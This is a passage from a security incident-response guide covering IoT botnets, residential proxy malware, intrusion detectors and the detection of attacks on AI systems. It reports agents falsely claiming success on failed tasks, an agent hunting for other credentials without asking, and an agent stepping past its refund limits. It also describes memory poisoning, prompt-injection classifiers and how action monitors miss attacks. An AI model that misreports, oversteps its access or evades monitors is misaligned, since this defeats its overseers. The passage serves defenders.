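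In an internet-wide scan, researchers send a message to every public IPv4 address and record which devices respond. A national CSIRT can use the results to find cameras with a known flaw and warn their owners before an attack. Scans mostly find vulnerable devices, which may or may not be infected. They miss devices behind a router that blocks incoming connections, including most TV boxes. The newer IPv6 address range is far too large to scan completely.

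National CSIRTs also receive infection reports from groups such as the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation. Many of these reports come from sinkholes. To create one, investigators take over a domain or server that infected machines contact for instructions, then record the addresses of the machines that connect. A connection is strong evidence of infection because a healthy device has little reason to contact a botnet's control server.

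The number of IP addresses linked to a botnet is weak evidence of how many devices are infected. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports a sinkholing operation, supported by Shadowserver, against Sality, a botnet of ordinary computers. Investigators had linked more than 11 million addresses to Sality, although its operator never had access to more than about one million machines at a time. Part of the difference arose because machines joined and left the botnet over many years, but internet providers also reassign addresses, so one machine can appear under several. To trace an infection, the national CSIRT has to give the provider both the address and the exact time of the connection, because only the provider knows which customer held the address then. The customer still has to work out which device was responsible.

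It is unclear how much national CSIRTs gain from outside data. For *The Use of Public Data and Free Tools in National CSIRTs' Operational Practices*, Kassim, Li and Arief (2023) searched the websites of 100 national CSIRTs and 11 organisations that connect such teams, and reviewed 24 research publications. They found only fragmented accounts of how teams use public data and free tools, and little about whether staff consider them useful.

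### How an anomaly detector works

Lists of bad domains and infection reports catch only attacks that someone has already identified. An anomaly detector instead learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alert when traffic differs too much from it. Kitsune, which Mirsky and colleagues published in 2018, is a well-known early example that can run on a simple router. It examines each packet, the small unit in which networks carry data, in four steps.

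Kitsune first describes the packet's context in numbers, called features. A single connection request looks the same whether it comes from a customer or is one of a million in a flood, so Kitsune calculates 23 statistics about recent traffic from the same sender and between the same two machines. These include the number of packets, their average size and the variation in the gaps between them. Calculating them over five time windows, from a tenth of a second to a minute, gives 115 features. Kitsune saves memory by discarding old packets and keeping only their contribution to the statistics, which it multiplies by 2^(−λt), where t is the time in seconds since the last update and λ sets how fast old traffic fades. With λ = 0.1, a packet's weight halves every ten seconds.

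The second step is to model normal traffic. Kitsune uses autoencoders, small neural networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal traffic reconstructs similar traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly. Kitsune groups features that tend to rise and fall together and trains one autoencoder on each group. A final autoencoder learns how the groups' errors normally relate.

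The third step is the error score. For n features with true values xᵢ and reconstructed values yᵢ, the score is

RMSE = √( Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² / n ).

Suppose a group has three features, each scaled between 0 and 1. A camera's normal traffic might have the values 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, which the autoencoder reconstructs as 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Only the second value is off, by 0.1, so the score is about 0.06. During a flood, the values might be 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, which the autoencoder reconstructs as 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6. Each value is off by 0.3, so the score is 0.3.

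Finally, Kitsune compares the score with a threshold. The simplest threshold is the largest score seen in training, multiplied by a safety margin of 1 or more. If the largest training score was 0.08 and the margin is 1.5, Kitsune raises an alert at 0.12. A larger margin means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks.

Mirsky and colleagues tested Kitsune on a network of eight surveillance cameras and on a Wi-Fi network with nine connected devices and three computers, where they infected a camera with real Mirai malware. They recorded nine attacks in all, including floods, wiretaps and an attempt to insert false video. Kitsune did nearly as well as methods that could go over the whole recording repeatedly, and did better on some attacks. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, it processed about 5,400 packets a second, enough for roughly 19 of the cameras.

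The tests were easier for Kitsune than a real network would be. It trained on the first million packets of each recording, which covered between 8 and 52 minutes of traffic. Such a short period may not include a nightly backup or a software update, and either could later set off a false alarm. The model will also treat an existing infection as normal, as would a MUD profile derived from observed traffic. Mirsky and colleagues therefore suggest adding a detector based on known attack patterns if the network may already be compromised.

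The Kitsune paper reports how many malicious packets the system caught when 0.1% of normal packets triggered an alert. The eight cameras in the tests together send about 2,300 packets a second, so that rate would produce around 200,000 false alerts a day. A working system has to combine these into far fewer incidents before anyone sees them. The researchers also set the alert threshold using knowledge of which packets were malicious, which a response team would not have.

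### Why high laboratory scores do not carry over

Many later detectors learn from recorded traffic in which each connection is labelled normal or malicious. Their published scores are often close to perfect. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Random Forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, correctly classified 99.79% of test records from TON_IoT, a dataset of connected-device traffic, and 95.08% from the more general UNSW-NB15 dataset. When trained on one dataset and tested on the other, it scored 38% in one direction and 40% in the other.

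Part of that fall may come from using fewer features rather than from the change of network. Hossain and colleagues used all the available features for the first tests, but for the second they used only the seven that the two datasets share, such as duration and number of packets. They did not report how well those seven work within one dataset. Still, the Random Forest was wrong more often than right in the second tests, so it had clearly learned something specific to its training data.

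Logistic regression, a simpler method, scored a respectable 78% on TON_IoT after training on the other dataset, but it was a bad detector. It caught 99.8% of the attacks but, judging by its precision, also flagged nearly all the normal records. About 78% of the records were attacks, so a program that always raised the alarm would have scored just as well. The detector would be useless on a real network, where almost all traffic is normal.

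Datasets have so many attacks because researchers usually create them by running attack tools on a test network. For example, Radanliev and colleagues chose the BoT-IoT dataset for its realistic traffic, but its attacks are simulated. An attack tool may also produce thousands of almost identical connections within minutes. If some of these end up in the training data and others in the test data, the detector is tested on near copies of its training data, a problem called leakage. Removing exact duplicates, as Hossain and colleagues did, leaves the near copies in place. Splitting the recording by time or by attack session is safer.

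A detector can also learn patterns specific to one test network instead of the signs of an attack. In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) trained a decision tree and three small neural networks on one industrial dataset, Edge-IIoTset, and tested them on two others. Earlier researchers had found that the port number alone could give high accuracy on a popular dataset because its attacks always used the same ports, so Hakim and colleagues replaced exact port numbers with four broad categories.

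The two best detectors then relied overwhelmingly on the categories. The most influential category was 96 times as common among attacks in the training dataset as among attacks in Gotham 2025, a recording of 104 devices, and 435 times as common as among attacks in the third dataset, WUSTL-IIoT-2021. Leaving ports out altogether does not solve the problem either. Hakim and colleagues cite an experiment by Bilal and colleagues (2026) in which the detectors used neither ports nor addresses. Their macro-F1, a score that combines missed attacks and false alarms, still fell by up to 30 percentage points when they were applied to another dataset.

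The mix of traffic in the test also affects the results. Many researchers test on equal numbers of normal and malicious records, but attacks made up only 10.6% of the natural Gotham sample and 7.3% of the WUSTL sample. Hakim and colleagues found that switching from the equal mix to the natural one could reverse which network seemed harder. Their WUSTL results call for some caution because that dataset lacks four of the 16 features, which they filled in with zeros.

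Attackers can also change their traffic to evade a detector. For example, they can scan one address a minute instead of a hundred a second, use the same ports as ordinary devices, or copy the timing of a camera's normal messages. Hakim and colleagues simulated evasion with a program that repeatedly alters the numbers describing a connection and checks whether the detector's result changes. A detector's resistance to this attack was unrelated to how well it worked on new networks, so a team has to test for both. The simulation doesn't require anyone to send the altered traffic, so some of the altered records may be impossible for a real device to produce.

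Retraining on a small labelled sample from the new network helped some of Hakim and colleagues' detectors much more than others. A response team considering a product should therefore test it on its own network rather than rely on the vendor's score on a public dataset. The team should run the product for several weeks without acting on the alerts, and carry out a few harmless test attacks.

### Ten infected devices among 10,000

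Even a detector that is 99% accurate produces mostly false alarms when infections are rare. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 devices, of which 10 are infected, and the detector catches 99% of infected devices but wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones. It will flag about 10 infected devices (0.99 × 10 = 9.9) and about 100 healthy ones (0.01 × 9,990 = 99.9), so only about 9% of its alerts are real. Investigating all the alerts at 15 minutes each would take more than 27 hours. The same calculation applies to detectors for other rare events, including prompt injection.

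A second check can change the result dramatically, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

| Method | Infected devices flagged | Healthy devices flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% |
| Plus an independent check that is equally good | 9.8 | 1.0 | 91% |
| Plus a weaker independent check (90% detection, 5% false alarms) | 8.9 | 5.0 | 64% |
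| Plus a check that repeats half of the detector's false alarms | 9.8 | 50.0 | 16% |

Two anomaly detectors that watch the same traffic are unlikely to be independent. If a software update makes 50 cameras contact a new server, both may flag all 50. A better second check uses different evidence, such as a look-up of a known botnet domain or a Shadowserver report. The weaker check in the table would still be well worth having, but it would miss one of the ten infected devices, so a team should keep unconfirmed alerts for a while in case new evidence arrives.

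The inventory can help as much as a second detector. Suppose the team learns that one model of TV box is suspect, and it has 100 of them, including all ten infected devices. Running the original detector on only those boxes would flag, on average, 9.9 infected devices and 0.9 healthy ones, so about 92% of the alerts would be real.

### Residential proxy malware

A residential proxy service routes its customers' traffic through a device in a home or office, so the traffic appears to websites to come from an ordinary household or business address. Some people knowingly install the software in return for a small payment, but many others do not know they are taking part.

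The Android devices in BADBOX 2.0, a large botnet, had malware installed before sale, downloaded it when first switched on, or got it from an app the owner installed from an unofficial shop (Claremont Graduate University, 2025). Videostrong's boxes loaded their malicious code only after the first start, so they passed Google's certification tests. Criminals also break into clean devices. *D-Link, Ubiquiti devices hijacked by hackers to plunder stolen bandwidth* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that attackers had installed legitimate bandwidth-sharing software on hijacked network devices. Malware scanners may not flag this software because it is legitimate.

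Botnets such as Mirai are fairly easy to notice because they scan networks and flood targets with traffic. *'Popa' Botnet Linked to Publicly-Traded Israeli Firm* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Popa, a botnet of TV boxes, keeps an encrypted connection open for long periods and creates a tunnel when a customer needs one. XCPE receives its orders over MQTT, a messaging protocol that many legitimate devices also use. A streaming box normally exchanges a lot of encrypted data with many servers, so a few more connections are hard to notice.

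The ratio of uploads to downloads may be a better sign. A person streaming a film downloads far more than they upload, while a proxy uploads about as much as it downloads because it forwards nearly everything it receives. An evening of streaming can still hide light proxy use. Proxy use is much easier to detect on a digital picture frame, which should contact only one or two services. A router that allows only those connections would block most of the proxy traffic even if nobody detected it.

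The networks are very large, although nobody has a reliable total. Google found more than 1.3 million TV boxes in the XCPE botnet and expected to cut off at least 10 million more devices by acting against the criminals who used it. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) quotes the founder of Synthient, a company that tracks proxy services, calling the 1.3 million "highly conservative". In July, Google (2026) had estimated that NetNut, the proxy network behind Popa, contained at least 2 million devices. *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services* (Muncaster, 2026) cites a Digital Citizens Alliance figure of 20 million connections in the United States alone, and *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home* (Whittaker, 2026) cites worldwide estimates in the tens of millions of devices.

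These figures cannot be added together because some count devices and others count connections, one device may belong to several networks, and proxy companies buy capacity from each other, especially after the authorities disrupt one of them. Sundvall and Brunsdon saw no fall in look-ups of proxy domains after Google's action against the IPIDEA network in January 2026. Across their customers, these look-ups grew from nearly 400 billion a month in January 2025 to more than 500 billion in April 2026.

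Criminals and spies use these proxy networks heavily. In one week of June 2026, Google saw 316 clusters of malicious activity coming through suspected NetNut devices. A company attacked this way can sometimes recognise a proxy by its timing. The device in the house acknowledges network messages quickly, but the encrypted session runs to the proxy's distant customer, whose replies take longer. The proxy operator can hide the difference by making the device delay its acknowledgements.

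A proxy creates two problems for the organisation that owns the device. If a customer of the proxy service attacks someone, the victim's responders will correctly trace the attack to the organisation's address, and the organisation will need its own traffic records to show that the source was, say, a TV box in a meeting room. The proxy may also let outsiders into the local network. Kimwolf infected millions of Android TV boxes by exploiting a weakness in proxy services to reach other devices on the same networks. Krebs reports that XCPE was also present in telehealth devices and digital signs, so a hospital that finds it on one device should check the others nearby.

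## Detecting attacks on AI systems and telling them from faults

Responders often find an infected camera because it contacts a server it has no reason to contact, but an AI system under attack may use only its normal services and accounts. The call centre assistant promised free returns after a customer asked an ordinary question. It had searched the approved store and replied through the usual channel, so the SOC had no malicious file to fingerprint or suspicious address to look up.

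*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) shows how closely an attack can resemble routine work. An attacker plants a note in an agent's memory, and the agent later retrieves it and e-mails stored information to the attacker. An agent that reminds colleagues of a deadline also retrieves a note and then sends an e-mail. In harmless sessions with 13 models, a detector for this theft flagged every session in which the agent retrieved something from memory before sending a message, and no others. Its false-alarm rate therefore depended on how often each model retrieved from memory. The theft and the reminder differed only in the recipient's address, which the detector ignored by design. Checking recipients against a list of known addresses would separate the two, but would also flag the first message to every new customer.

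Familiar signs of an attack still apply to the ordinary IT around the model, such as a stolen access key, a login to the document store from abroad or a model file with a changed hash. But the team has to know what is normal to recognize them. Saul (2026), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, reports that customers of Amazon's cloud often omit the accounts, keys and tokens that AI systems create from their inventories, so they have no baseline when an attacker steals one.

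### Classifiers for injected instructions

The most direct defence against prompt injection is a classifier that checks outside text before it reaches the model and scores how likely the text is to contain an instruction. The application blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Many of these classifiers are small and freely available, and a team can add one without changing the model.

Published scores are a poor guide to choosing a classifier. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 classifiers on the kind of text that agents receive from their tools, such as calendar entries and order records. AgentDojo and τ-bench, two collections of simulated agent tasks, include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a model, once in a clean environment and once with attacks planted in it, and labeled an output as injected if it differed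 between the two runs. The tests also included BIPIA, a collection of e-mails, tables and code with inserted attacks. For the catch rates below, each classifier's threshold is set so that it flags 1% of harmless text.

| Classifier | Harmless tool outputs flagged at the default setting (AgentDojo / τ-bench) | Injections caught, AgentDojo | Injections caught, τ-bench | Injections caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
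| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% / 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% / 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% / 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% / 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% / 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% / 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

Some of these classifiers would make an agent almost unusable at their default settings. PIGuard gave its highest score to a tool output that contained only a notice of a password change, and ProtectAI v2 would have stopped 69% of the AgentDojo tasks. Another classifier flagged 93% of the harmless outputs in τ-bench.

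The differences seem to come from training. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 examples from BIPIA, which explains its high score there. They also trained it on 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of inside tool outputs. It caught those no more often (52%) than the nine that were not in its training data (56%). Horizon-Labs was trained on injections planted in documents and tool responses, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and the tests. A team should therefore prefer a classifier trained on the kind of text its agent reads, and test it on the agent's own tool outputs.

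Apart from PIGuard, even good classifiers caught no more than 39% of the BIPIA attacks that asked the model to do an unrelated but harmless task. These figures are slightly too high, because Liu set each threshold using the same harmless text as the test.

Harmless text about security is especially likely to cause false alarms. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a classifier that had an F1 score above 0.98 but flagged about a third of the harmless security-related prompts they had taken from public sources. No threshold solved the problem. Training on harmless prompts that resemble attacks removed nearly all the false alarms on prompts the researchers had written themselves, but left most of those on the public prompts. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be difficult, so there would be fewer false alarms with an ordinary shop's AI assistant, though there might not be with an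 IT help desk assistant that reads tickets about phishing and suspicious instructions.

Injections, like infected devices, are rare, so most alerts will be false. If five of the 50,000 tool outputs that an agent reads in a day contain an injection, a classifier that catches 82% of injections and flags 1% of harmless text would raise about four real alerts and 500 false ones. A detector's published precision, the share of its alerts that are real, can be higher than its precision in use if the events it detects were more common in the test. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 97% to 99% for a detector of failed agent runs, but 87% of the runs in that test had failed. The paper concludes that most alerts would be false at realistic failure rates.

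### Unusual tool calls

A monitor that checks an agent's actions can catch an attack regardless of how the attacker worded the instruction. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a monitor for the company's programming assistant. A classifier, instead of the user, approves or blocks risky actions such as running commands or sending data outside. Users had been approving 93% of these actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which might mislead the classifier, and the tool outputs, which might contain injected instructions. A separate check scans the tool outputs, so an attacker has to get past both that check and the classifier.

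The classifier's first stage is fast and leans towards blocking, and it wrongly flagged 8.5% of calls. The second stage applies reasoning only to the flagged calls. Together they wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's employees. They missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. Because there were so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier now runs by default on four subscription plans, so response teams may see its refusals in developers' records.

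More general monitors do much worse. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites an experiment in which generic rules about tool calls flagged about 70% of successful AgentDojo attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. A general-purpose model watching the agent can raise even more false alarms. In *AgentForesight* (2026), GPT-4.1 raised an alarm in 86% of sound runs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 43%, compared with 2.4% for a small model that the researchers trained for the job. In faulty runs, the small model identified the right step about 60% of the time.

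None of these monitors would have helped with the free returns, because the assistant called no unusual tool and the damage came from what it wrote.

### Documents, memory, answers and cost

An alert on the retrieval store could have caught the free returns before any customer read about them. The simplest rule flags every change made outside the normal editing process. A second rule can flag new entries that contain instructions, web addresses or payment details. Only the second rule could catch an attacker who uses a real editor's account.

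Memory is harder to monitor because an agent routinely writes to it. The team can record which outside text led to each new note and first check notes that came from e-mails or web pages. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, describes unusual memory use as little explored.

A team can detect changes in the assistant's answers by regularly asking it a fixed set of questions with known answers. Asking "How much does a return cost?" would have exposed the planted entry within the hour. Detecting rare errors takes many more questions. If an attack spoils one answer in a hundred at random, 20 test questions a day will miss it on 82% of days, while 300 will miss it on 5%. Standard questions are unlikely to reveal a backdoor that needs a particular trigger, however many the team asks. Statistical measures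 of drift cover more conversations, but they also react to new products, seasonal questions and every planned model update.

A rise in token use and cost can indicate an attack that needs many queries, such as copying a model through thousands of them. It can also come from an agent stuck in a loop, which is usually a fault, or from extra traffic after an advertising campaign. An attacker can avoid detection by spreading queries over many accounts to keep each one below its limit, and a single injected sentence adds too little to either token use or cost to notice.

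### Complaints and the agent's own account

Agents do not reliably report their own failures. In tests reported by *CURA* (2026), an agent claimed success on 64 of the 71 tasks it failed. It never used the command for declaring failure in about 9,100 calls. An external alarm, based on signs such as the agent's effort and changes on the screen, caught 42.3% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the task ended, with a false-alarm rate of 6.6%. Nobody had attacked the agent in these tests, but a hijacked agent's reports would be even less reliable.

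Staff can review some completed tasks instead. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a simple classifier that selected 10% of runs for review found 72% of the false claims of success, while the strongest language model used as a judge found 13%. Half of the runs the classifier selected contained no false claim. These figures imply that about 7% of all runs ended in a false claim. Attacks are much rarer than that in most systems, so a reviewer would have to read far more records to find each one.

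User complaints sometimes reveal a problem that every automated check has missed, but they can be slow. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports that people took between 13 hours and 60 days to notice silent failures in one production agent system. An automated observer then ran on that system for 12 days without raising an alarm, but no one found any failures of the kind it looks for during that time, so its accuracy in live use is still unknown. Users also have little reason to report errors that benefit them, such as a return made free by mistake, so the first warning may come from warehouse staff.

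All the rates given here come from fixed sets of attacks or failures, and detectors generally catch fewer attacks when attackers adapt to them. CoSAI points out that monitors that use a language model need protection too, because injected text can mislead them.

### Triage

When an alert or complaint looks serious, the person on duty can work through four questions:

1. Did it really happen, and is it still happening?
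2. Can the system act on other systems or on physical equipment?
3. Which component is affected?
4. Is it an attack, misuse, a fault, or an agent acting without instruction?

In CoSAI's triage, responders confirm and classify the incident before they assess its impact. It seems better to investigate the cause last. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a presentation for In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, Brennen (2026) warns that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed. Responders can learn from the inventory within minutes what the system is able to do, which determines how quickly they must act.

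To confirm the problem, the team saves the original prompt and answer, then repeats the prompt several times, since the answers may vary. The team also looks for other users with the same problem. If the AI system is an agent with tools, the team must check whether it has already used them.

The second question covers the tools and accounts an agent can use, and any other system that acts on its output automatically. A model that only produces a number can still cause harm if that number controls a valve. The team should also ask whether a person checks the output before it takes effect, because there is more time to respond when an employee reads a false answer first than when the answer starts a conveyor.

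The quickest way to find the affected component is to compare cases that share some components but not others. If two assistants use the same model but different documents, and both misbehave, the team should suspect the model or its provider. If only one misbehaves, the cause is more likely to be its documents, instructions or tools. A problem that recurs across one user's conversations suggests that the assistant's memory is affected. The team should then check the change log for the suspected component, but a recent change is only a lead, because some attacks can stay dormant for weeks before they are triggered.

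### Attack, misuse, fault or uninstructed action

Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, slides from a NIST workshop, distinguish attacks on AI from harm caused by misuse and harm caused by malfunction. They take their definition of an attack from a playbook by the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with industry. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) defines a fourth category, the control incident, in which an agent takes significant action that nobody directed and so compromises the limits its operator set.

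| Category | Meaning | Example in the call centre |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Someone without lawful authority actually or imminently threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system, of a system it enables or creates, or of information stored on either | An outsider edits an entry so that it promises free returns |
| Misuse | Someone uses a working system to cause harm | A customer has the assistant write convincing scam messages |
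| Fault | The system malfunctions and causes harm without an attacker | The assistant mistakes a holiday offer for permanent policy |
| Uninstructed agent action | An agent takes significant action that neither its operator nor an attacker directed, and so compromises the limits its operator set | The assistant may not issue refunds, so it finds another account's password and issues one |

The key practices are ten voluntary recommendations, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The three agencies say that some practices may also apply to companies that deploy agents. They call these agents "super intelligence" agents, but their description fits AI agents in general. They recommend a channel for outsiders to report incidents, which is sensible because the company whose system an agent has entered may notice it first.

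NIST, NSA and CISA classify behaviour caused by a prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor as instructed behaviour. If an agent starts a conveyor at night because of a hidden sentence in a report, the primary cause is an attack. If the agent starts the conveyor because it chose this as the quickest way to finish its task, the event is a control incident. The conveyor's records would be identical in both cases, so responders may have to leave the event unclassified if they don't have a copy of what the agent read.

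The agencies treat an AI system as the source of a control incident, and any system or information as the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both. For example, an agent that breaks into another company's server without instruction also causes an ordinary security incident there. The definition of a control incident excludes actions directed by the operator or by "any adversarial source", but it is less clear about customers. An ordinary customer whose careless request leads an agent to do more than it should may be neither an operator nor an adversarial source.

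In practice, these categories are often hard to tell apart. CoSAI gives the example of an assistant that closes a curtain when its user says "thanks", and calls it a rogue agent. That label would be right only if nobody had planted an instruction to wait for the word. Raunak and Cihon count model theft as an attack but classify copying a model through its answers to train an uncensored version as misuse, though the provider might see the same flood of queries in both cases. Raunak and Cihon also classify an agent that games its goal as a malfunction, whereas under the October definition it could be a control incident if it got around a control.

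Anthropic's list of reasons for dangerous actions distinguishes between an agent that exceeds its authority and one that makes an honest mistake. In one case from the company's records, an agent met an authentication error and began searching for other credentials without asking. In another, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. A response team would need to examine the agent's permissions in the first case and how the agent identifies its target in the second.

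Setting a threshold for what counts as an incident saves work but can exclude attacks that don't visibly disrupt the system. SecurityWeek reported that CISA, for an exercise with more than 50 AI experts, considered only incidents serious enough to disrupt the system's behaviour and require intervention. The theft of customer records through a chatbot that otherwise works normally might not meet that threshold. Responders may get clearer guidance, since NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of NIST's incident response guidelines among the areas for future work.

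### How often the cause is an attack

Brennen reports that In-Q-Tel and the firm BNH.AI analysed 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found no attacker in 95% of them, which leaves about eight attacks.

The sample ends before chatbots and agents that read outside text came into wide use, so it offers little evidence about prompt injection. It is drawn from press reports, which may miss quiet data thefts because the victims may never know about them, whereas journalists hear about a discriminatory hiring tool from the people it rejected. The sample also includes kinds of harm, such as discrimination, that rarely reach a SOC. Neither the NIST workshop slides nor Saul's account of Amazon's customers gives a newer count, and the share of today's AI incidents that are attacks is unknown.

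The old figure still supports treating a fault as the more likely explanation for a strange answer when there is no other evidence, but new evidence can quickly change that. Suppose 5% of incidents are attacks, and the team finds an unexplained edit to the retrieval store made shortly before the trouble began. If such an edit turns up in 60% of attacks and 3% of faults (both invented figures), finding one multiplies the odds of an attack by 20, from 1:19 to 20:19, or a probability of about 51%. If 20% of incidents were attacks, the same edit would raise the probability to 83%.

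The cause remains uncertain in both calculations, so the team should save the evidence as if an attack had occurred. Copying the logs and documents takes little effort, and the team may not be able to copy them a week later.

### Severity, and a camera that miscounts people

The three agencies recommend scoring severity by factors such as what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems, but they leave defining the scores to future work. A response team can start with a simple scale like this one, which nobody has yet tested on real incidents.

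| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and equipment | No physical effect | Injury or damage possible, but an independent safeguard works | Injury or damage possible, and no safeguard is known to work |
| Other systems | A person reads the output before anything happens | The system can change records or spend money, and staff can reverse it | The system can act irreversibly or reach systems outside its task |
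| Information | Nothing confidential at risk | Internal information at risk | Personal data, passwords or trade secrets at risk |

The highest rating in any row sets the level, because an average could hide a danger to life. The team adds one level if the harm may be continuing and nobody can yet stop it. If a fact is unknown, the team assumes the worst case it cannot reasonably rule out. The table does not include the cause, because a forklift injures people just as badly after a fault as after an attack.

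Suppose a warehouse uses cameras and a model to count the people in each aisle. Supervisors use the count for roll call during a fire, and driverless forklifts speed up in any aisle where the count is zero. On Tuesday night the cameras install a new model from the manufacturer. On Wednesday morning a supervisor sees four people in an aisle, but the screen shows two. The SOC has no alerts, and the cameras' traffic looks normal.

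The supervisor asks a colleague to walk past one camera ten times, with the forklifts stopped in that aisle, and the system misses her three times. If the system normally missed 2% of people, the chance of three or more misses in ten would be less than one in a thousand, so the problem is real. It can also affect physical equipment, in this case the forklifts. Nobody on the shift knows whether the forklifts' own sensors can stop them in time at full speed, so the first row is at level 3. The danger is continuing, which raises the incident to level 4. The supervisor limits every forklift to walking pace, at which its sensors are known to work, and the incident drops to level 2 before anyone has found the cause.

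The team then looks for the affected component. Six cameras that were offline on Tuesday night still run the old model and count correctly in the same aisles, which points to the update. Several causes remain possible.

| Finding | More likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All updated cameras miss people, mostly in poor light | A fault in the new model |
| The installed file's hash differs from the manufacturer's | Tampering on the way to the camera, or a damaged download |
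| Only people wearing a certain pattern disappear | A backdoor or an evasion attack, unless staff received new vests that week |
| One camera misses people, at times when stock goes missing | An evasion attack, or an insider who has changed the settings |

An agent acting without instructions is an unlikely cause, because the model only counts people and cannot choose actions. This cause would be more likely if the warehouse used an agent to install updates. A matching hash would rule out tampering after the manufacturer released the file, but not poisoned training data.

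If the hash differs and a second download from the manufacturer doesn't match either, the team should raise the incident to level 3. Someone may have put their own software on cameras that film staff and connect to the warehouse network. That affects the rows for information and other systems, even though the forklifts are now safe. If the hash matches and the manufacturer's other customers report the same misses in poor light, a fault is much more likely. The incident then stays at level 2, and supervisors call the fire roll by hand, until the cameras have a model that counts correctly.

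## Investigating and cleaning up compromised devices

Restarting an infected camera or router often removes the malware, so many owners try it first. Restarting also erases the best evidence of how the attacker got in, and the attacker can usually get in again the same way. A response team therefore collects evidence before cleaning up, unless the device is endangering someone.

Earlier research cited in *A tool to support the investigation and visualization of cyber and/or physical incidents* (Macedo, Wanous and colleagues, 2021) found no complete, standardised approach to forensic investigation of connected devices. The paper's tool puts alerts from networks and from physical systems, such as door access controls, on one timeline and estimates how likely each alert is to be a real incident. The security operations centre that supplied the data had detected no incidents, so the study could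 not show that the tool helps an investigation.

### Collecting evidence from a device

Investigators generally start with the evidence that will disappear soonest. They leave the device switched on, note how far off its clock is, and photograph its cables and lights. If the device is attacking others, they can move it to a closed network without cutting its power, which stops the attack and preserves the contents of its memory.

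The team captures network traffic first because doing so changes nothing on the device. It copies all traffic to and from the device at a switch or router, and keeps copying during the rest of the work. A few minutes are enough for a camera that is scanning the internet. Residential proxy malware may send almost no traffic until a customer rents the connection, so the capture may have to run for a day or more. The capture shows the addresses of the attacker's servers, and the team can search its other records for devices that contacted them.

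Investigators next examine live memory. Many connected devices run a form of Linux, and an investigator who can log in can list the running programs and copy a suspicious one out of memory. This works even if the malware has deleted its own file, because Linux keeps the contents available until the program stops. Logging in has risks, since every command overwrites a little memory and some malware records the administrator's password. Many cameras don't allow such a login, and for those the network capture may be the only record of what was running.

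The team then copies the stored firmware, which is the software and settings that remain when the power is off. It compares the software's hash with that of the clean copy made during preparation, and looks for new accounts, changed scheduled tasks and an altered update address. A restart does not erase these changes, but a factory reset erases most of them.

The team examines the manufacturer's cloud service and the owner's phone app last, but within the first hour it should ask the manufacturer to preserve its logs before they expire. The cloud logs may show logins, commands and the date of each software update. The app may hold old notifications and a list of people with access to the device. If the cloud logs show that a stolen account sent a valid command to a camera, and the camera's firmware is clean, the team can secure the account and leave the camera alone.

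Sometimes the team can copy the firmware only by opening the device and connecting to its circuit board, or by removing the memory chip. This takes specialist work and may destroy the device, so it is worthwhile only if the result could change what the team does next. Suppose an organisation has 200 suspect TV boxes and doesn't know whether the malware survives a reset. Replacing the boxes would cost $12,000, resetting them would cost $2,000, and having a laboratory examine one to see whether a reset works would cost $3,000. If there is an even chance that a reset is enough, examining a box first costs $10,000 on average (3,000 + 0.5 × 2,000 + 0.5 × 12,000), which is less than replacing them all. With only 20 boxes, replacing them all would cost $1,200, which is less than the examination alone. The calculation doesn't apply if someone has been hurt or a court will need the evidence.

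### Mirai and the limits of a restart

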